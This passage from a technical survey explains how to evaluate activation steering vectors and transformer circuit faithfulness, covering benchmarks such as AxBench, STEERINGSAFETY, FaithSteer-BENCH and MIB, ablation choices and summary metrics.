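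Two later benchmarks criticise AxBench's choice of material. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that its concepts are often very specific and are not organised by subject or level of detail, and that its instructions were not written to test particular concepts. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering in several languages, notes that AxBench covers only English. AxBench also tests behaviours that are easy to request in a prompt, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, so its results may be a poor guide to behaviours that are hard to request in words.

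### Whether prompting still leads

Newer steering methods have closed much of the gap. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrOSV, which adds a trained vector to just four prompt tokens and none of the answer tokens. Training sets both the vector's direction and its strength, so users don't have to choose a strength for each concept afterwards. The comparison below uses AxBench's overall score and includes RePS, an earlier trained steering vector.

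| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

PrOSV beat prompting on two of the three models and lost clearly on the third. Its lead on Qwen is small and was measured on 100 concepts instead of 500. In the experiments that tested the training method, GPT-4o mini both wrote the training answers and judged the outputs, so a trained vector may score higher partly because it copies the judge's style. PrOSV's advantage also depends on short prompts. When Bao and colleagues used prompts of about 1,000 tokens, prompting had the highest overall score on all three models.

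In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single network that edits activations to fit a written description, such as a request to be concise and harmless. They compared it with the unsteered model and four other interventions on AxBench's ten-concept subset, but did not include prompting, so the results do not show whether UniSteer works better than prompting.

### Choosing the strength on separate prompts

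A steering vector's score depends heavily on the strength at which it is applied. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) measured this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from pirate speech and punctuation habits to personality traits and deception. It tested strengths from 1 to 20 and used GPT-4.1 to rate the answers from 0 to 100. As steering strength increased, the target trait became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A test at one arbitrary strength could therefore be below the peak or well above it.

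The experimenter should choose the steering strength, like any other setting, on one group of prompts and report its score on another. Suppose strength 2 scores 0.9 on the first group and 0.70 on the second, while strength 4 scores 0.8 and 0.75. The experimenter should report 0.70, because strength 2 did better on the first group. Switching to strength 4 would use the second group to make the choice, so its score would no longer be an independent test.

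The score used to choose the steering strength also matters. Choosing the strength that produces the most of the target trait may result in answers that no longer make sense. AxBench avoids this by choosing the strength with the best overall score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which tests autoencoder directions on the same benchmark, does the same, but then uses the concept rating alone to check whether a direction's label is accurate. This is sensible because a label can be right even if the model writes badly under steering.

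Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, using five instructions to choose the strength and another five to compute the final score. With only five instructions to choose from the 14, they will sometimes pick a strength that is not the best, which lowers the final score. Prompting has no strength to choose, so some of its lead over the simpler vectors could come from noisy selection. Using more instructions to choose the strength would reduce the problem.

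The best steering strength can also depend on how many examples were used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. Each vector therefore needs its own sweep of strengths, since comparing vectors at a single strength would partly measure which one that strength suits.

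### Variation between prompts and behaviours

Two vectors can have the same average effect but differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one raises the logit difference by 1.0 on each of ten prompts, while another raises it by 3.0 on five of them and lowers it by 1.0 on the other five. Both average 1.0, but the second vector makes the behaviour less likely on half the prompts. An evaluator should therefore report the spread of the effects, such as the standard deviation (0 for the first vector and 2.0 for the second), and the share of prompts on which steering moves the model in the wrong direction.

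For logits, the evaluator can compute that share just by comparing each prompt's steered and unsteered runs. Free answers need more care because a model that samples its words at random can give a worse answer by chance. The evaluator can sample several answers per prompt with and without steering and compare the averages. Comparing two batches of unsteered answers shows how often an apparent change in the wrong direction occurs without steering.

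According to Bas and Novak, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that many behaviours barely responded to mean-difference vectors at any layer or strength, and that some moved in the opposite direction. Irrelevant features of the prompts explained a substantial part of the variation in how individual inputs responded. The letter effect that Gao and colleagues found shows how an irrelevant feature can produce a steering score.

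Bas and Novak compared steering with a simple role-playing prompt for the same model, and found large differences between kinds of behaviour. These are the average ratings for the target trait:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

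They conclude that steering can strengthen a general disposition but has trouble supplying the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, but their sweep over strengths ranks the categories differently, with persona types reaching some of the highest peaks and personality traits peaking lower. The ratings in the table also cover only the trait. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, while the two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4. Steering's small leads on the trait could become losses under a score like AxBench's, which falls sharply when any one rating is low.

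Bas and Novak could not predict which behaviours would respond to steering from the size of the separation between positive and negative examples. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering strength was −0.045. Evaluators need to measure and report each behaviour separately, because a single average would hide both the 3-point lead on personality traits and the 38-point deficit on public figures.

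## Measuring side effects and testing steering under harder conditions

A steering vector that makes a model more cheerful may also make it worse at arithmetic or more likely to agree with its users, because the later layers use the edited activations for everything they compute. An evaluation that scores only the intended behaviour will favour strong vectors even if they damage other behaviours. It also can't show whether the effect depends on the vector's direction or whether any vector of the same size would have produced it.

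### Comparing vectors at equal side effect

Suppose that at strength 1, vector A raises the log-odds of positive words by 2.0 and vector B raises them by 1.5. A has the larger effect on positive words, but it may also disturb unrelated text far more than B does. Comparing the vectors at equal strength can be unfair even when they have the same length, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

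Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at an equal side effect. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They run the model on neutral sentences with and without steering, and compare the probabilities it gives to the next token:

K = average over the neutral sentences of Σ p₀(t) × ln(p₀(t) ÷ p₁(t))

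Here p₀(t) is the probability of token t without steering, p₁(t) is its probability with steering, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. K is zero if steering changes none of these probabilities. With a vocabulary of just two words, "late" and "full", and two neutral prompts, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Without steering | With steering | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The train was" | late 0.5, full 0.5 | late 0.6, full 0.4 | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020 |
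| "The bus was" | late 0.9, full 0.1 | late 0.8, full 0.2 | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037 |

K is the average of the two, about 0.029. Steering moved ten percentage points of probability on each prompt, but the second prompt contributes more to K because steering doubled the probability of an unlikely word.

At small strengths, the effect on the target grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while K grows with its square. Suppose that at strength 1, K is 0.08 for A and 0.02 for B. Halving A's strength reduces its K to about 0.02 and its effect to about 1.0. B is the better vector at that K because its effect is 1.5.

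For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker set the budget to the K that the mean difference produces at a fixed, fairly low strength. They computed K on 200 sentences from Wikipedia, tried six strengths for each direction, and estimated the effect at the budget by interpolating between the two nearest strengths. They interpolated on the square root of K, which rises roughly linearly with strength. A single budget could happen to suit one direction, so they also tried budgets from a quarter to four times the original. Their conclusion about which directions steer best broadly held.

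Sadeghi and Becker point out that vectors with equal K on neutral text can disrupt the task by different amounts. Two vectors could have the same K on Wikipedia sentences while one of them ruins the model's arithmetic, because those sentences rarely require arithmetic. K also covers only one token after each sentence, and divergences add up over a longer answer. If steering caused a divergence of 0.03 at every token of a 100-token answer, the total would be 3, and a typical answer from the unsteered model would be about 20 times less probable under steering (e³ ≈ 20).

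### Random, reversed and unrelated vectors

Some answers change under almost any steering because the model was already close to giving a different one. An experimenter can measure this by steering with a random vector of the same length as the learned one. If the random vector disturbs neutral text less than the learned vector does, a stricter test is to scale it up until both have the same K.

Sadeghi and Becker used the stricter test when they steered three models towards answering factual questions with "I don't know". They looked separately at two kinds of wrong answer. In the first kind, uncertain errors, all six of the model's attempts were wrong and it seldom repeated the same wrong answer. In the second, at least one of the other attempts was right, so the model could reach the correct answer.

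| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in "I don't know" on uncertain errors, learned vector | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| The same, random vector | 7 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| Errors with a reachable answer that became correct, learned vector | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| The same, random vector | 6% | 6% | 9% |

The learned vector clearly does something that a random vector doesn't, since it produces many more admissions of ignorance at the same K. The 11% of answers corrected in Llama is weak evidence that steering helps a model recall facts, because the random vector corrected more answers in the other two models. These percentages come from only 71, 33 and 35 questions. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied.

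A single random vector can have an unusually weak or strong effect by chance. With 20, the experimenter can see how much their effects vary and whether the learned vector's effect lies outside that range.

Reversing the vector tests whether its direction represents the behaviour. If it does, adding the vector should increase the behaviour and subtracting it should reduce it. A vector that only damages the model will tend to lower its accuracy in both cases.

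In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined these controls in a test on six models. They trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect answers and used its weights as the steering vector. On 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions, Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave wrong answers 56% of the time without steering. Adding the vector at strength 5 lowered this to 52%, and subtracting it raised it to 61%. The difference between adding and subtracting was 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a random vector and 0.3 for a random vector perpendicular to the learned one.

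A perpendicular control vector adds little to a random one, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is already almost perpendicular to any given direction.

Across the six models, the learned vectors' effects ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. Cho and colleagues also report specificity, the learned vector's effect minus the perpendicular vector's, which ranged from 4.1 to 9.6 points. The lowest specificity is higher than the lowest effect, so in at least one model the perpendicular vector must have moved the error rate at least 1.3 points the wrong way. Subtracting that negative effect makes the learned vector look more effective than it was. Publishing both effects as well as the difference avoids this.

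A harder control is the vector for an unrelated concept that the model does use, such as formality. A random vector may have little effect because the model doesn't use that direction for anything. If a formality vector with the same K reduced wrong answers as much as the correctness vector did, the reduction would not be evidence of a direction for correctness.

None of these controls protects against marking errors. A simple way to mark free-form answers is to count the words they share with lists of right and wrong answers. But "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" shares its key word with the wrong answer, and a correct answer in unusual words may match nothing. A vector that made the model vaguer would reduce the overlap with wrong answers without making the model more accurate. The random control would miss this if only the learned vector made the model vaguer. When steering changes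 the score by only a few points, marking errors could account for much of the change, so a person should read a sample of answers from both the steered and the unsteered model.

### Unintended changes in other behaviours

K takes little compute but doesn't show which behaviours changed. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered one behaviour at a time and then measured the others. Its benchmark has 17 datasets in seven areas, including reasoning, hallucination and political views. It tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The five target behaviours included two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of social bias.

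They summarise the unintended changes in a number they call entanglement, which is the root mean square of the difference between steered and unsteered scores across every dataset outside the target area. Squaring gives extra weight to changes concentrated in a few datasets. If three datasets change by 0, 0 and 12 points, the entanglement is 6.9, but if all three change by 4 points, it is 4.

The largest unintended changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouritism towards certain brands, and in moral and political judgements. Entanglement in the worst-affected area was above 10% for Llama and around 5% for the other two models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2% in every case. An evaluator who tested only general ability would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects.

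Squaring also removes the sign of each change, so making a model less sycophantic counts as much as making it more sycophantic. For some behaviours, neither direction is better. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right, and an average of the signed changes over the two models could have shown no shift. Steering aimed at behaviours other than refusal sometimes made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

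Two steering vectors with similar benefits can have opposite side effects. In Llama, a contrastive mean-difference vector and a vector from principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation) both raised accuracy by about 50% on a test of invented facts. However, the mean-difference vector made the model contradict a supplied text more often, while the principal component vector made it do so less often.

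These side effects appeared even though Siu and colleagues, by default, discarded any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Removing that limit often more than doubled the entanglement, so the limit helps. But with the limit in place, the change in Llama's worst area was still above 10%, so a small divergence on ordinary text doesn't guarantee small changes elsewhere.

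Siu and colleagues limited the models to 64 tokens with no reasoning, so their results don't cover damage that builds up over a long answer. They also found that steering sometimes stopped a model from giving a valid answer to the political questions, so they compared the probabilities of the two options instead. This separates a change of opinion from a failure to follow the format. Anyone deploying the steered model should count format failures separately, because they are also a side effect.

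### Changing the prompt but not the vector

A steering vector may work on the prompts used to tune it but fail on others. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose one strength for each method and model, then keep it fixed while they make the test harder. They surround the question with instructions about a role or point of view, replace the answer labels A and B with 1 and 2, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. In another test, they rebuild the vector from as little as 5% of the original examples.

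A method has to pass three gates:

- The first is for control on ordinary prompts. The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and the effect must not vary too much between prompts.
- The second is for general ability. Average accuracy on four standard tests must not fall by more than 0.02.
- The third is for robustness. Under the worst of the harder conditions, the average probability of the target answer must be at least 80% of its value on ordinary prompts.

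Ding and colleagues applied all three to steering towards refusal, with two methods and four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the mean-difference vector raised the probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77, which was high enough, but the gain of 0.12 was too small. In Gemma-7B, it raised the probability by 0.16, but only to 0.58, which was too low. Ding and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting results on separate development data, so other values would be defensible. However, lowering the required gain to 0.10 would not have let any of the eight pass. Only the two vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat had both a gain of at least 0.10 and a probability of at least 0.70, and the effects of both varied too much between prompts.

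Only the mean-difference vector in Gemma-7B passed the third gate. The numbers behind that pass are odd, as the results for that method show:

| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, Base64 question | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

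All four models end up at 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. Gemma passes because its score started lower and so dropped less. Llama-2-13B-Chat fails with the same score on the encoded questions.

The retention score also omits the unsteered model's performance on the encoded questions. Models this small may be unable to read Base64, in which case a low score would reflect that inability rather than a failure of steering. A better measure would compare the steered and unsteered models under each condition and report how much of the difference between them remains.

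The other harder conditions had milder effects on this behaviour. A role instruction raised the score for Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86, but without the unsteered score we can't tell whether the instruction alone caused the increase. Mean-difference vectors built from 10% of the examples scored within 0.03 of the originals in all four models. So the paper's general warning about brittleness applies much more to encoding than to a shortage of examples, at least for refusal.

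On general ability, the mean-difference vector passed in all four models, and the other method, which uses a probe's direction, failed in all four. The benchmark also includes a vector from principal component analysis. Averaged over eight target behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, this vector reduced accuracy by 0.14 to 0.20 on three of the four standard tests, while the mean-difference vector changed accuracy by no more than 0.01 on any test. But Ding and colleagues chose each vector's strength only for its effect on the target behaviour, which gave 20 for the principal component vector and 1 for the mean-difference vector. The principal component vector might have done much less damage at a lower strength, so the comparison doesn't show which vector steers better for the same side effects. The four tests also mostly measure the kind of ability that Siu and colleagues found steering hardly affects.

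### More specific requests and other languages

More specific requests also make a test harder. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that varies how specific the requested behaviour is, and finds that steering controls the model less well as requests become more specific. For example, a vector might reliably make a model sound cheerful but fail to make it express cheerfulness in one particular way. Similarly, Bas and Novak found that steering strengthened broad personality traits but did poorly at imitating a particular person. A good score on a broad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that steering will work on a narrow one.

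CLaS-Bench tests whether steering can make a model answer in each of 32 languages and whether the answer keeps its meaning. The translation test in FaithSteer-BENCH changes the language of the question and covers only one language besides English, so it can't measure whether control over the answer's language varies between languages.

### Combining the effect and the side effect

An evaluator who has measured both the effect and the side effect still has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. Here are four invented vectors and the no-op, with the effect measured as a change in log-odds:

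| Option | Effect | K | Effect ÷ K | Loss (10 × K − effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.01 | 120 | −1.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.04 | 50 | −1.6 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.10 | 30 | −2.0 |
| D | 1.8 | 0.06 | 30 | −1.2 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

A trade-off curve plots the effect against the side effect and leaves out any option that has a smaller effect and a larger side effect than another option. This rules out D, because B has a larger effect and a smaller K. The curve doesn't show which of the remaining options is best. One way to choose is to pick the option with the most effect per unit of side effect, which is A.

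One way to choose between the options is to set a hard limit on the side effect and pick the option with the largest effect within that limit. With a limit of 0.05, this selects B. Another way is to minimize a weighted loss, which includes the side effect multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 10 per unit of K, this selects C.

The ratio is the least reliable of the three. Since K falls with the square of the strength, halving A's strength would leave an effect of about 0.6 and a K of about 0.0025, which doubles the ratio to 240. A weaker push therefore always scores better, even when it does almost nothing. Siu and colleagues divide by entanglement, which should fall more slowly than K, but they also found high ratios for weak effects. One method had ratios for reducing bias of 7.05 in Gemma and 8.70 in Qwen, although it reduced bias only a little.

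A negative ratio means that steering made the target behaviour worse, since entanglement can't be negative. They describe it as a sign that a method adds more entanglement than improvement, but such a method would have a ratio between 0 and 1.

A hard limit makes sense for a side effect that no benefit could justify. But it doesn't penalise a K of 0.049 at all and rejects a K of 0.051. It can also exclude every direction a method produces, as Siu and colleagues' limit did for one method and one target behaviour in Gemma-2-2B. The only remaining choice is then the no-op.

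With a weighted loss, the result depends on the weight given to the side effect. In the example, C is the best choice at a weight of 10, B at 20 and A at 50, and above 120 it is best to leave the model unchanged. Few people could say in advance how much weight a unit of KL divergence should get. A weight is easier to defend when the side effect is something concrete, such as the number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own limit or weight.

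## Measuring what a circuit does by removing it or keeping it alone

Removing a circuit tests whether the model needs it for a task, and removing everything else tests whether the circuit is enough on its own. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. The results also depend on what replaces the removed parts, and researchers have no standard way of replacing them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

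### Whether the model needs the circuit and whether the circuit is enough

Suppose heads A and B can each copy the right name to the output, and one copy is enough to give the full logit difference of 4.0. A circuit containing only A is then sufficient for the task, because the logit difference is still 4.0 when only A is kept. But A isn't necessary, because B can still copy the name when A is removed. Now suppose instead that head C finds the name and head D copies it. C is necessary but not sufficient, because D still has to copy the name to the output.

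A circuit easily passes the removal test if it contains parts that the model needs for every task. For example, removing the first layer would ruin performance on the indirect-object task and every other task. The experimenter should therefore also run the damaged model on unrelated text.

An experimenter can also run both tests in reverse, by starting with a prompt that has a different answer and copying in activations from the original prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that copying in only the circuit's activations is a looser test of whether the circuit is enough, because information from the original prompt can travel along connections outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit during a run on the original prompt blocks those connections.

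### What to put in place of a removed part

Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 when the right name is Alice and 4 when it is Bob. The part common to both prompts, 5, might signal that a name comes next, while the difference of 1 either way shows which name. On a Bob prompt, the common ablations do the following:

| Ablation | Replacement for 4 | What the later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
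| Zero | 0 | Neither signal |
| Mean | 5 | A name comes next, but not which one |
| Resample, from an Alice prompt | 6 | A name comes next, and it is Alice |
| Optimal | The constant that does least harm to the task | The most useful signal that ignores the prompt |

Zero ablation gives later layers a value they may never otherwise receive, so the model may fail because the input is strange rather than because it lacks information. Adding random noise to the embeddings has the same problem. Mean ablation uses a value closer to the head's normal outputs, although in this example the head never outputs the mean, 5. Resampling uses a value the head does produce, but the replacement can add evidence for a wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one.

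In 2024, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which learns the replacement values together with the choice of which parts to keep. These values don't vary with the prompt, so the test measures how much worse the model performs when a part can no longer respond to the prompt. The drawback is the extra training.

The choice of replacement activations can change the score even when every part of the model is ablated. Miller and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on naming which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated every part, the model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used resampling instead, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

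The choice of ablation method can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled rather than trained, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Resampling leaves these intact because they are the same in every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need that connection. Zero ablation destroys them, so the circuit has to include it.

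An earlier study tested three search algorithms that rely on resampling, but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on individual connections and scored all three against the resampling circuit, which all three recovered perfectly. For the indirect-object task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the parts that make the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the parts that determine which name.

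### Removing components or connections

Researchers describe a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. Removing a node changes the input to every later component, while removing an edge changes only what one component receives from another. The residual stream is a sum, so an experimenter can remove a single edge by replacing one term in the recipient's input.

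Removing edges is more precise than removing nodes, but a model has far more edges. Pythia-410m, a small language model, has about 80,000. An experimenter can be even more precise by removing whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level of detail at which it was proposed. If the claim is that one particular connection (edge) matters, then keeping every connection from the same head lets the circuit use connections that aren't part of the claim. Wang and colleagues described their indirect-object circuit in terms of edges but tested it by removing nodes.

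### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A common definition is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is a performance score such as the logit difference, C is the circuit and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. If the circuit scores 3.3, the empty circuit 0.5 and the full model 4.0, then f = 2.8 ÷ 3.5 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's score. The value exceeds 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that lower the score, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than nothing.

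Some studies divide the circuit's score by the full model's without accounting for the empty circuit's score. Here, that would give 3.3 ÷ 4.0 = 0.83, but an empty circuit would still get 0.13.

When the replacement activations come from a prompt with a different answer, a circuit can score half the full model's performance with no ability to pick the right name. The empty circuit takes every activation from that prompt, so the model answers that prompt instead, and its logit difference may be −4.0. A circuit that can't choose between the two names has a logit difference of zero, but if the full model's is 4.0, it still scores f = (0 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5.

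A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. In the earlier example, the circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1. But removing A leaves the circuit with a logit difference of zero and the full model with 4.0, so the circuit is incomplete. The results should match for every group of heads in the circuit, but 26 heads form about 67 million groups, so researchers test a selection.

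A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts. Without this requirement, the whole model would pass as a circuit, because it is always perfectly faithful and complete. Wang and colleagues counted a head as necessary if removing it noticeably changed the score after they had removed some of the circuit's other heads. This test keeps backup heads in the circuit, since a backup matters only once the head it backs up is gone. Other studies report the circuit's size as a share of the model.

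### How the score of one circuit changed

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the measurement. They found that reasonable alternatives could push the score above 100% or below 0%. The directions were as follows:

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the token positions the circuit specifies |
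| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the right name comes second | Higher than where it comes first |
| Average each prompt's percentage | Much higher than dividing one average by the other |

The last row concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The second prompt dominates this average because the full model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one there. On a few real prompts, the percentage reached the tens of thousands.

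The median above 100% is the most worrying result because it comes from removing edges at specified positions, a test that matches Wang and colleagues' claim more closely than their own did. By that measure, the circuit leaves out something that normally suppresses the correct name.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while scoring far above that on some prompts and far below it on others. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

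### Scoring a method over many circuit sizes

Most search methods rank a model's edges by importance and keep those above a cutoff. A lower cutoff gives a larger circuit, which usually has higher faithfulness. To compare methods without picking a cutoff, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure faithfulness at many sizes and compute two scores:

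- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole model. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1. Zero is best.

For example, suppose f is 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.0 for four circuits of evenly spaced sizes. CPR is their average, 0.90. Their distances from 1 are 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and CMD is the average of these, 0.25. If the third circuit scored 1.0 instead of 1.3, it would match the model better and CMD would improve to 0.175, but CPR would worsen to 0.825.

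CPR therefore rewards circuits that outperform the full model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, which makes it suitable for finding components that help with a task. CMD rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its weaknesses, so it suits explaining how the model works.

The benchmark tests ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. Seven of them are at or below 10%, but because the scores are areas, that range contributes only a tenth of the total. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% of the edges and matched the model from 10% upwards would have a CMD of 0.075. By comparison, random edges have a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2 small, the same as a method whose circuits recover nothing at half the edges and everything at 100%. Someone who wants a small circuit should look at the whole curve, because performance at small sizes has little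 effect on the summary score.

### What the benchmark found

Mueller and colleagues used four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They scored GPT-2 small only on indirect objects because it gets almost no questions right in the other tasks. Each prompt has a fixed partner that supplies the replacement activations, so the ablation is the same for every method. Researchers can submit methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. For indirect objects, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

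The most direct way to rank edges is to replace the value of one edge at a time and measure the change in the logit difference, which takes a separate run for each edge. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's original and replacement values by the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the edge's value. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, so a refinement called integrated gradients combines the gradients at several steps between the two values.

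*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and the table compares two of them with earlier methods. The CPR for random edges comes from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), which used the benchmark's public test set.

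| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects: CMD | CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Replacing each edge in turn | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| With integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
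| With integrated gradients, on nodes | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 2025 entry: hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| 2025 entry: filtered edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

A method can have a CPR of 2.30 and a CMD of 0.02 because the benchmark builds a different circuit for each metric. For CPR it keeps the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD it keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. This explains why plain attribution patching, on the indirect-object task in Qwen, does no better than random edges on CPR but far better on CMD. It seems to detect which edges matter but not whether they help or hurt.

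Node-level circuits do badly partly because the benchmark measures circuit size in edges. It counts all of a kept node's outgoing edges, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly.

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three attribution methods and a method that learns which edges to remove. It had the highest CPR in all three columns, but the team ran it on only these three of the benchmark's 11 combinations of model and task. The filtered-edges entry drops edges whose effect changes sign between samples of the training data, then chooses a balance of helpful and influential edges. It did well on CMD almost everywhere, but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric, though they did not compare running times.

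These scores measure how well a circuit performs, not whether it contains the right edges. To check the edges, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task and computed how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81. Replacing each edge in turn reached 0.28, worse than random edges at 0.44, even though it was among the best methods on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it ignores how edges act together.

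The benchmark's other track tests whether a part of the model stores a particular variable, which removal can't show. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, which requires carrying a one. The experimenter replaces the part that supposedly stores the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the part does store the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42, and no other wrong answer counts as support. The best method in the original benchmark learned which directions in the activation vector to replace. It produced the predicted answers 54% of the time in Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, compared with 35% for replacing the whole vector. In Gemma-2 the averages were 31% and 29%, which is little evidence that the method isolated the carry in that model.

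### An objection to CMD

Edin and colleagues object that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding the components that work against the right answer. Suppose four components contribute 3, −2.5, 2 and 1.5 to the logit difference, for a total of 4, and the empty circuit scores zero. A method that measures all four correctly will pick 3 and −2.5 as the two most influential. That circuit has f = 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125, which is 0.875 away from 1. A method that misses the negative component will pick 3 and 2, so its circuit has f = 1.25, which is only 0.25 away from 1, and it gets a better score despite being less accurate.

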